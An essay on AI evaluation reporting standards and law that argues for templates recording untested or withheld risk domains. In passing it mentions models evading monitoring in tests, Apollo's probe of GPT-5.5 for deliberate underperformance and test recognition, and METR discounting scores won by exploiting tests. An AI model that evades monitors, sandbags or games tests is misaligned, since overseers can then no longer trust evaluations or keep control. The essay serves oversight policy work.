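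Many forms still contained mistakes. Five of the questions introduce a group of follow-up questions. For example, authors who answer "no" to "Did you use or create scientific artifacts?" (such as code or datasets) should not answer "yes" when asked whether they documented those artifacts. In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference forms (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves in this way at least once. (The abstract gives a figure of 6%, but the detailed counts support the higher one.) Software could prevent these contradictions by disabling the follow-up questions after a "no", as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

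Explanations for "no" answers were often short or missing. Jinnath and Zhao counted 2,074 of them in the main conference, of which 213 were empty and another 721 had ten words or fewer. They classed both groups as failures, 45% of the total. That seems too harsh on the short ones, because an author who only used an AI tool to fix grammar can explain this adequately in eight words. The empty ones are harder to defend, and they show that the form made authors choose an answer but didn't make them give a reason. Empty explanations were most common, at 17%, for the question on whether the paper discussed potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao suggest banning empty boxes and setting a minimum word count. The ban is sensible, but a minimum word count would probably make explanations longer without making them better.

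More than half of authors did not answer "yes" to the question about risks, though some of their papers may have had few risks worth discussing. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that dealt only with technical details. The worst form gave more than 40 references to fewer than five sections of the paper, so a reviewer would have to do a lot of searching. Jinnath and Zhao matched the "yes" answers to the sections that authors cited, but they did not systematically check whether those sections answered the questions, so the share of false answers in 2025 is unknown. They also did not compare these forms with ones that earlier conferences had kept private, so publishing the forms may have helped somewhat.

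### What carries over to AI evaluation reports

Mandatory fields work best when everybody agrees on what goes in them. In a drug trial, for example, death is a very clear measure, so a zero in the mortality table has a fairly precise meaning. If a drug killed 3% of patients, a trial of 100 patients would have no deaths only about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A reader who sees "0 of 100" can therefore be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 3%, at least for patients like those in the trial.

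Most AI evaluation results can't be read that way. Suppose Larkfield gives a model 100 chances to evade its monitoring software and the model never succeeds. A better prompt might have produced 40 successes, and Larkfield's 100 attempts weren't drawn from any agreed population of attempts. If a form required a number under "loss of control", Larkfield's zero would look as reliable as a death count, but readers could conclude much less from it.

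The simpler entries on a domain template are more like the mortality table. Once the template defines loss of control, it is mostly a matter of fact whether Larkfield ran a test for it and whether Larkfield has a result that it isn't publishing. The medical evidence is most encouraging for AI on these entries. Making the "Result" field mandatory won't solve the harder problem of deciding what Larkfield should write there.

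AI evaluation also lacks the large number of similar cases that made the medical studies possible. DeVito and his colleagues could calculate a meaningful reporting rate because 4,209 trials were due to report results under the same rules. A handful of companies release the most capable AI models, and each new model may come with different tests. If Larkfield entered "Not tested" for loss of control in three reports out of five, nobody could tell whether that was unusual. AI evaluation also has no public register of evaluations that have started. Outsiders use such a register to tell when a clinical trial's results are overdue. Without one, they would not know about an evaluation that a developer had abandoned, whatever the template required. COMPare needed the same kind of earlier record to find missing outcomes.

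Somebody must also be able to refuse an incomplete form, and it matters what the author loses if they do. NeurIPS requires the checklist with every paper, so organisers get one from everybody, but they don't verify most of the answers. The National Library of Medicine reviews what trial sponsors send, but a sponsor that sends nothing has so far risked little more than a letter. An AI template could easily have both weaknesses. Developers might ignore it, as many sponsors ignore the trial registry, and those that filled it in might answer as carelessly as some NLP authors. To avoid this, a regulator or a large customer would have to make a completed template a condition of something developers want, such as permission to release a model or a contract to supply it, and then pay somebody to check the entries.

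*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS require every paper about a highly capable model to list its safety claims. For each claim, authors would state its scope, the evidence a reader would need to judge it, and whether they will share that evidence publicly, only with confidential reviewers, or with nobody. Reviewers could challenge that choice. Authors who share the evidence with nobody could still mention the claim, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

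This proposal is a good way to penalize withholding results, which the NLP checklists never did. An author with a hazardous result could keep it private and would have to claim less. But the list covers only the claims authors choose to make. If Larkfield wrote a paper about its cyberattack and biology results and made no claim about loss of control, it would have nothing to enter for that domain, and reviewers would have no empty field to reject. The proposal would also apply only to conference papers, and developers don't need a conference's approval to publish a system card.

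## What do AI reporting standards ask about untested or withheld results?

Several voluntary standards cover what an AI evaluation report should contain. They call for much more detail about the tests described in a report than about tests left out of it. Some also require evaluators to state what they didn't do in the tests they describe. None of the standards appears to include a fixed list of risk domains for evaluators to address, so Larkfield could follow most of them closely and still write nothing about loss of control.

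### How STREAM grades a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, is the most detailed of these standards. Its eight designers, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford, consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and leading AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and weapon that the test concerns |
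| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

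Under STREAM, a report earns 0.5 for partially meeting a criterion and 1 for fully meeting it. For the criterion on uncertainty, a report needs a confidence interval or similar measure to earn 0.5, and must also state how many times the evaluator ran the test to earn 1. A report that gives a score of 47% with a 95% interval of 42% to 52% therefore earns 0.5, or 1 if it also says the figures come from ten runs. Mentioning the ten runs without the interval earns nothing, because further details don't count until the report meets the minimum. STREAM considers a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full marks on every criterion. It gives half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

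Graders count only information in the report itself. If a benchmark's paper includes human scores and a developer's system card doesn't repeat them, the card fails the criteria on human comparison, even though a reader could look up the paper. With this rule, graders can confirm that something is missing by searching one document, whereas they could never be sure if they had to search every paper and blog post. Likewise, a third-party evaluator's separately published results don't improve the developer's grade unless the developer includes them in the report.

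### Where a report has to say no

Criterion 4(iii) is STREAM's closest equivalent to an entry on a domain template. It covers tests run under alternative conditions, such as the same questions with weaker safeguards or better tools. The report must give the results of these tests or state that the evaluator ran none.

Suppose Larkfield adds a biology benchmark and gives the model 60 written questions with the normal safeguards on. If its report doesn't mention other conditions, the report scores 0. If the report says that Larkfield tried no other conditions, it scores 0.5, and if it also explains that the developer supplied only one version of the model, it scores 1. The report would also score 1 if Larkfield had run the questions again with the safeguards off and clearly reported both results. Because explaining why a test wasn't run scores the same as running it, Larkfield has less reason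 to pretend it ran the second test, but the score doesn't encourage it to do so.

STREAM illustrates this criterion with invented results. A model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with additional supporting software, and 63.7% with that software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts counted. Somebody who saw only the first figure would underestimate what a patient attacker could get from the model. STREAM adds that regularly reporting such variations may help to combat cherry-picking. It doesn't normally accept a change in how the evaluator samples the model's answers as an alternative condition, so a developer can't satisfy the criterion by rerunning the same test with a slightly different setting. But a developer that tried three serious variations and reported only the mildest would probably get full marks, because the grader would have no way of knowing about the other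 two.

Several other criteria also require a statement when the answer is no, though they don't all do it in the same way.

| Subject | What the report must state if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did anyone check the automated grader against people or another grader? | That nobody did; a reason earns the full point |
| Did anyone try to get round the model's safeguards? | That nobody did; a reason earns the full point |
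| Is there a comparison with human performance? | Why there isn't one |
| Did the developer register in advance what would change its conclusion? | That it didn't, to earn the full point |
| Were there notable uncertainties or disagreements about the results? | That there were none; describing how staff would have handled one earns the full point |
| Were there problems while the human experts took the test? | Nothing |

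The statement about disagreement takes a developer almost no effort to write, but it is more useful than silence because a member of the safety team who objected can point to it if it is false.

The last row is weak because the report must mention problems with the human test only "where applicable". STREAM places a similar condition on several other details. Its designers acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one of these requirements, and that this may not affect the score. A report that mentions no problems might come from a study in which every expert worked hard, or from one in which half of them rushed through the questions to get paid. A simple remedy would be to require developers to state whether there were any problems, as the criterion on disagreements does.

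### Details too sensitive to publish

STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if the developer confirms in the report that it has shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them, called an attestation. This requires more than the "Withheld" entry on a domain template, which shows that a result exists but not that anyone outside the developer has seen it.

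The standard also includes a good example of how a developer could report a withheld result. In a fictional report, a developer writes that it assessed 12 chemical and biological threat scenarios but can't describe them in detail because of information hazards. It ranks this testing as important evidence and states that the results did not justify a higher risk category. Six government biosecurity experts then independently confirm the risk category. From these few sentences, a reader learns how much testing took place, why the details are missing, and whether the results supported a higher risk category. Larkfield could put the same information on one line of a template.

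The rules for attestations are looser than this sample suggests. They require a statement "relevant to" the missing information, which could mean that the independent party only read the results, or that it also agreed with the developer's conclusion. If the missing information is how testers got around a model's safeguards, a footnote requires only that the developer share it with at least one third party. The rules also don't prevent the developer from choosing a sympathetic reader.

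### The domains that STREAM doesn't grade

A grader using STREAM version 1 could not score any part of Larkfield's original report. STREAM's criteria cover only chemical and biological benchmarks, but the report's 50 exercises test hacking, and its biology experiment is a human uplift study. An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, for example that evaluators should point out if a study lasted days when the real concern is what a novice could learn over months, but it has no scoring system. Larkfield's report also omits loss of control, and a grader looking at chemical and biological benchmarks has no reason to ask about it.

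Selective reporting is also possible within biology. A developer that ran five benchmarks could publish only the two least worrying, describe both thoroughly, and collect most of the available points. One criterion asks the developer to describe any other important evidence behind its conclusion, where an honest developer could mention the other three benchmarks. If a dishonest developer left them out, its report would look the same as one from a company that ran only two.

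STREAM's scope is narrow partly because its designers had limited time and partly because they saw more agreement about dangerous capability levels in chemistry and biology than in many other areas. They thought extending the standard to cyberattack or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward, and they expected to revise it as evaluation methods improved. But even if every domain had its own version, a reader would still have to notice which one the developer had not used. A template with a line for each domain would make the omission visible. It wouldn't require agreement about danger levels, because people can disagree about how much hacking skill is too much and still agree on whether Larkfield tested for it. A STREAM-style description could then go under each "Result".

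### AEF-1 and SecureBio's promises

AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluators such as Larkfield. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also organised the open letter on embedded evaluators. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the group's public launch in San Diego, announced a new standard for independent evaluations, presumably AEF-1. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard, under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. Other members of the forum may interpret those headings differently.

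Some domains go untested because a developer gave too little access, so the first heading is the most relevant to the "Not tested" entry. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. In its reports, it discloses which versions it had for each test and for how long. It also promises to say when it had too little access to assess any relevant aspect of capability or safety, and how that likely affected its judgment of the risk.

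Under the same rule, Larkfield would have to disclose that it had eight days of access and that this was too short for the planned loss-of-control test. That would be an improvement on the blank in its report. But the rule depends on what the evaluator considers relevant. If Larkfield had never planned to test for loss of control, it wouldn't have found its access too short and would have nothing to declare.

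SecureBio also promises to disclose which evaluations it ran and what results it got, apart from sensitive material. An evaluator that ran six cyberattack tests and reported only the four that the model failed would break such a promise, but under STREAM's approach it would only have to describe those four well. Outsiders would still need some way to find out about the other two. SecureBio also discloses any funding for the work in its public reports. If there was none, it discloses that too, which is a small negative statement.

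SecureBio withholds material if it is hazardous or is protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by using a reference set called BioTIER, consulting people in academia, civil society and government, or both. Developers can identify confidential business information before publication, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

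Suppose Larkfield redacts one test. If it writes that the redaction does not materially affect its conclusion, a reader can judge the conclusion from the evidence on the page. If it writes that the redaction does affect the conclusion, the reader knows that the visible evidence is not enough and that somebody with clearance ought to see the rest. If the report said only "Withheld", the reader would not know which was the case.

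The promise applies only to redactions in published reports. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it plans to continue publishing separately from developers "when necessary and helpful". Those qualifications are sensible for an organisation that works on biological weapons risks, but they mean that an entire assessment could go unpublished without anyone having to disclose that it took place. A mandatory template would fix this only if evaluators had to complete one for every assessment they started.

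### Guides that focus on how to run a test

Governments have concentrated on helping evaluators run sound tests. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to acknowledge what they left out, but only within the capability they chose to measure. If all of Larkfield's hacking exercises involved websites, Larkfield should mention that they did not cover industrial control systems, but the advice gives it no reason to mention loss of control. The guide also does not cover red-team testing, tests of agents on long tasks, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the main kinds of test an evaluator would need to assess loss of control. This may change, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first and predicts that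 later work will pay particular attention to agents.

Some of the guide's advice could help to expose selective reporting. Evaluators who try several prompts or settings should record which ones they tried, which they discarded and why. They should also develop their methods on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. The guide's best practice is preregistration, in which evaluators plan, review and approve their experiments and draft the report before they start work with the model. If Larkfield had drafted a report with a heading for loss of control, deleting it later would at least have left a trace. But the International Network mostly tells evaluators to keep such records, and doesn't require them to publish the discarded attempts or the original draft.

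The guide also asks evaluators to report any model output that describes the situation as a test, since the model may then behave differently. If a report mentions no such output, there may have been none, or nobody may have read the transcripts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) has a better rule, which asks how assessors looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, and how any confirmed cases affected the score or its interpretation. An evaluator that never looked would have to say so or leave an obvious gap.

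The playbook gives an example from Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5. Apollo suggested to the model that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but the model might have behaved differently if it had not suspected a test, so a report that left out this second finding would have been accurate but rather misleading.

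OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to be similarly open about effort. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The playbook tells evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound. They should also state whether refusals affected the results and, if so, how many samples were compromised, and show how the result changes when they exclude cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the test.

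These requirements are useful, but they apply only to tests that the evaluator reports. The playbook has no list of domains, and it explicitly leaves aside how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's tendencies, so it again omits much of the loss-of-control domain. Its list of details for future standards is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and it doesn't ask evaluators to mark where they have used this exemption. OpenAI's models are among those that outside evaluators test, so the company has an obvious interest in a broad exemption. Confidentiality is often a legitimate reason to leave something out, but it is harder to think of a good reason for not disclosing the omission.

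*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default. At minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any potential conflicts of interest. The post suggests that they consider withholding dangerous datasets, adversarial techniques that could help criminals, and test questions that might end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators who keep a dangerous dataset private should still explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with some synthetic examples.

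This is close to a declaration of withholding, but it mostly covers test materials. According to the post, decisions to withhold typically concern an evaluation's design. The post has much less about findings that an evaluator would rather not publish, such as evidence that a model can disable its own monitoring. An evaluator could follow ISED's advice on datasets and techniques without telling readers that such a finding existed.

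American guidance so far has a similar focus on method. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called NIST AI 800-2, which aims to encourage voluntary practices that make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and the International Network based much of its own guide on it. NIST is now taking comments until February 2027 on a separate draft about evaluating uplift. CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports, which ISED cites in its post as an example of a format it expects more evaluators to use.

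Audit Cards, a 2025 proposal described in STREAM's survey of earlier work, might help to explain why a domain was not tested. They report the circumstances of an evaluation, including limits on computing resources or data and whether anybody independently reviewed the work. A reader who knew that Larkfield had two staff and no access to the model's reasoning would find "Not tested" easier to interpret, but the report would still have to include that entry.

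### How the standards compare

The table covers the five documents with the clearest rules on these points. "Negative statements" includes any requirement to state that something did not happen or was not covered.

| Standard | Main subject | Fixed list of domains | Negative statements | Declaring what is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 | Chemical and biological benchmarks | No, one area only | Several, including no alternative conditions and no disagreements | Yes, with a statement from a third party |
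| AEF-1, as SecureBio follows it | Work by outside evaluators | None in SecureBio's account | Insufficient access, absence of funding | Yes for redactions, with their effect on the conclusions |
| International Network | Automated tests | No | Excluded aspects of the capability measured | No explicit rule |
| ISED | Evaluation reports in general | No | Limitations and unknowns | Partly, through general descriptions of withheld datasets |
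| OpenAI | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | No | Limits on elicitation | No explicit rule |

The second and third standards show most clearly why nobody has supplied the list of risk domains. SecureBio specialises in biology and has no reason to draw up a form for cyberattack. The International Network advises evaluators who may be testing AI on anything from science questions to customer service, so a list of catastrophic risks would be irrelevant to many of them. A list of domains makes most sense for a report on a whole model, and these documents mainly concern individual tests or evaluators. The absence of a list is therefore weak evidence that experts considered and rejected the idea.

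### The case against a rigid form

There is a serious argument against requiring a statement on every risk domain. ISED warns that "overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation", though it also considers templates useful if they remain flexible.

Developers could easily game a domain template. If a newspaper ranked them by how many lines of the form contain a result, a company with "Not tested" beside manipulation would look worse than its rivals. An engineer there might then spend an afternoon writing a 20-question quiz so that the entry could be changed to "Result". The company would have followed the rules, but the honest "Not tested" would have been better for readers because it didn't suggest that anybody had measured the risk.

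The risk that developers will game a reporting form can be a reason to make it stricter. STREAM was designed with this risk in mind. It avoids vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer built a test, because almost any sentence would satisfy them. It favours specific ones, such as whether the report states if anyone independently reviewed the answer key. If a template's line on manipulation also asked for the number of questions and what a low score could rule out, readers could see how little a quiz written in an afternoon had tested.

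More questions mean more work, however. At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one benchmark, and a developer can answer the five on interpretation once for the whole report. A developer with ten benchmarks could face up to 185 answers (10 × 18 + 5), though it could share some of the others between benchmarks too. The designers wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They hope the template may even save evaluators time. That seems plausible for a large company that has already done the work, but less convincing for a small evaluator. Careless answers on conference checklists suggest that tired authors fill in long forms poorly. A list of five domains with a short entry under each would take much less work.

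The worry about innovation is strongest when a standard prescribes the test itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when the software around it condenses earlier work and keeps the relevant parts available. If a regulator had fixed the testing software before anyone used this technique, the official results would now understate what the model can do. A domain template avoids most of this problem because it specifies only the risk domains to be covered. Larkfield could invent a new test for loss of control and report the results on the same line as those from the old one.

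METR keeps its tasks and scoring consistent so that readers can compare models. When it added tasks and switched to different software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. Maintainers of a list of risk domains could update the list in a similar way, by numbering each version and keeping old entries readable.

Companies may prefer assessments that fit their own circumstances. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry association, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" and calls for them to be "fit-for-purpose". It is reasonable for a company to decide which tests outsiders should run, but that isn't a reason to keep the decision from readers. If a developer thinks an outside test of manipulation would be a waste of money, it can say so on the form, and readers can decide whether they agree. ISED's request that disclosure be proportionate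 to a system's risk is a better objection. Five lines of "Not tested" on a small translation model would be little use to anyone, which is a reason to limit which models need the form.

STREAM offers a compromise between the two sides. Its questions are fixed, but its designers provide the template "purely for convenience" and invite evaluators to change it or use their own structure. An evaluator may delete the sentence about alternative conditions, but then loses the point. Evaluators can therefore write the report that suits their test, but graders have to read all of it to find out what is missing. With a form whose layout is also fixed, anyone can spot an empty line in seconds. Whether a domain was covered at all rarely takes more than a line to answer, so the loss of flexibility seems minor for that question.

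The rigidity objection is stronger when applied to the list of risks itself. A list drawn up in 2026 will omit any risk that researchers first take seriously in 2027, and a completed form could make readers less likely to wonder about that risk. Free-form reports would omit it too, but they don't look complete. Adding a line for other risks would help if evaluators used it, and so would printing the list's date at the top of the form.

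## What do laws and codes require developers to state?

Evaluators can ignore the voluntary standards without breaking any law, but developers of the largest models have legal duties in the European Union and California, and will have them in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The three American laws penalize developers for making false statements about catastrophic risk or failing to publish a proper report. Under these laws, whether a developer may leave out a risk domain depends mostly on what it promised in its own safety policy. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter because it names four risks that developers must always assess. However, developers send the full results to a regulator and publish only a summary.

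American securities law has a closer parallel to a domain template. Since at least 1965, companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to write something like "none" or "not applicable" under headings they would otherwise leave blank.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

A company can mislead investors by stating something false, by stating something true but leaving out a fact that changes what it implies (a half-truth), or by not mentioning the subject at all (a pure omission). Pure omissions are the hardest to punish, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) shows.

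A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

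Moab Partners, an investment firm, sued for securities fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). It argued that a separate requirement, Item 303, obliged Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue. The Court ruled unanimously against Moab. Rule 10b-5(b) bans untrue statements, as well as omissions that make the "statements made" misleading. A company that omits a fact Item 303 requires it to disclose doesn't break Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes something it did say misleading.

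Moab and the US government argued that reasonable investors know what companies must file, so leaving out a required fact is enough to mislead them. Economists would recognise this as the inference a sceptical reader draws from silence. The Court replied that Moab and the government had ignored the words "statements made" and turned a rule about fraud into a rule about disclosure.

Suppose a developer's model had evaded its monitoring in a test. Under the same distinctions, writing "Loss of control: not tested" would be a lie. Claiming that the model was fit for release because it had done well on safety tests for cyberattack and biology would probably be a half-truth. Publishing the scores from those tests, with no wider claim and no mention of loss of control, would look like a pure omission. A required entry on loss of control removes this last option, because leaving it blank would visibly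 break the rule.

The Supreme Court has said that a pure omission occurs "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). A regulator could try to give silence a meaning by ruling that a blank line counts as a statement that nobody ran a test. Requiring the words "Not tested" would be simpler and leave less room for legal dispute.

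*Macquarie* interprets one federal securities rule, so it doesn't decide what AI developers may leave out of a safety report. Legislators can also penalize omissions. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability when a company's registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein", and the Court contrasted that wording with Rule 10b-5(b). Moab lost because it was a private investor suing under an antifraud rule, but the SEC can still act against a company that ignores Item 303.

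### The securities rule that requires a "none"

Rule 12b-13, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 240.12b-13 Preparation of statement or report*, requires a company's report to contain the number and caption of every item on the form. If an item is inapplicable or the answer is negative, the report must include "an appropriate statement to that effect", unless the form expressly provides otherwise. This is why a software company's annual report has a heading for mine safety with "Not applicable" underneath. FindLaw's *§ 17.270.8b–13 Preparation of registration statement or report* has the same wording for investment companies.

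The mine safety line takes seconds to write, though it looks slightly silly, and a company that owned dangerous mines couldn't write it without lying.

A neighbouring rule, 12b-21, covers information that a company doesn't have (the end of the rule appears just before *§ 240.12b–23 Incorporation by reference* in the Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The company must either show that getting the information would take unreasonable effort or expense, or state that it has no affiliation with whoever holds it and report what happened when it asked. Larkfield could easily adapt this for its "Not tested" entry by writing that it asked for three more weeks of access and the developer refused.

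These rules work best when the headings are specific. Item 303 covers known trends in general, so a company could discuss several, leave out the worst and still have text under the heading. A separate item on shipping fuel would have required Macquarie to address the subject, but the SEC can't write an item for every regulation that might hurt some business. Specific headings are easier to write for AI, since four or five domains cover most of the catastrophic risks that developers and governments currently test for.

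### The four risks in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks specific to very capable models that could do widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, includes something the voluntary reporting standards lack, a fixed list of risks:

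- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

The Code lists AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as a possible cause of loss of control, but it does not give automated AI research a separate heading.

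Signatories must identify these four risks for every covered model and search for others. For each risk, they develop scenarios of how harm could occur, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They may reuse earlier assessments of the model that are still appropriate, but without one, a signatory can't satisfy the Code by writing "Not tested" beside manipulation. OpenAI doesn't track manipulation in its public system cards, but it has signed the Code, so its report to the EU ought to cover it.

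That report, which the Code calls a Model Report, must also cover the tests within each domain. Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so leaving out the most alarming cyberattack results would be a breach. The developer must also explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and how it tried to get the model's best performance, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The regulator might not notice a test missing from the report, but the developer must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after release and hand them over on request, so it would have to conceal the test there too.

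The Code also says signatories are supposed to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Under Measure 7.4, a developer that used none must explain which of two exceptions applied. Either the model was similar to, or safer than, one that had already passed, or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search.

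It is unclear whether each of the four risks needs outside testing. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, which implies that each does. But Measure 7.4 requires an explanation only "if no independent external evaluator was involved". A developer that hired only biologists could argue that it did not have to explain the lack of outside testing for manipulation or loss of control. A form with a line for external testing under each risk would remove the ambiguity.

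The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. That is longer than in current practice, where SecureBio had 15 working days for GPT-6.2 Astra and Larkfield had eight days in total. Because the figure is an example, a shorter test isn't automatically a breach, but the developer must report what access and resources it gave evaluators.

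### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Measure 7.7 allows no redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets much less information under Measure 10.2.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Full Model Report | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
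| Test results | All relevant results, with samples | High-level description |
| Permitted removals | Only those that national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Timing | By release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases | No deadline |

A developer can use the later deadline only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and the developer must send an interim report straight away. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to contain the evaluation results, so the AI Office might not see them until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

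Measure 10.2 does not require developers to mark what they removed from the public summary. The AI Office might read a full account of how a model evaded its monitoring, while the public summary contained a sentence about "robust mitigations" and no sign that anything was missing. Confidential reporting is a sensible way to handle information hazards and probably makes developers franker, but it does little for a customer choosing between two models or a researcher trying to find out what nobody has tested. A line reading "result supplied to the AI Office, withheld here" would help these readers without exposing dangerous details.

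Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show compliance in some other way.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce those obligations through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines on a developer that answers a formal request with incomplete or false information. A developer can therefore be fined for leaving information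 out, but only after the AI Office has asked for it.

A gap in a Model Report is a weaker basis for a fine, because the Code is voluntary. If a signatory's report left out manipulation, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had also failed to meet the Act's requirements, which include evaluating the model and assessing systemic risks.

The Commission also needs enough staff to read the reports. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted this chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. The fixed list helps because even an overworked official can check whether a report has a section on each of the four risks.

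### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the first of the three state laws. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature declared that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" from these companies, but it did not write a standard form.

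Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and none of them is a safety result. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
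- what else they did to follow their own safety framework.

Developers can put all of this in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators presumably has to say so in the third summary.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Manipulation isn't covered unless it leads to one of these. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely supervises also seems to fall outside the definition, although most of evaluators' hacking exercises would be relevant to such an attack.

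The law covers loss of control, but a developer that never mentions this risk hasn't necessarily broken it. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and their transparency reports have to summarise only the assessments conducted under that framework. The table shows how this would probably work for a large developer.

| What the developer did | Probable position under SB 53 |
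|---|---|
| Assessed loss of control under its framework, then left the assessment out of the report | Breach, because a required summary is missing |
| Promised an assessment in its framework and didn't conduct it | Breach of its own framework |
| Wrote a framework with no assessment of loss of control | Nothing to summarise, though the framework may be inadequate |
| Got a bad result and wrote "not tested" | Breach, as a materially false statement |

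The third row is the most worrying because the developer writes the framework and so largely decides which omissions are illegal. California's attorney general could argue that a framework that doesn't cover loss of control leaves out part of the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that the Act only requires it to describe how it "approaches" the subject.

Lawmakers deliberately left this much to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the Act, explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the questions that California still has to decide. That decision matters a great deal for omissions, because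 nobody can hold a developer to a vague promise.

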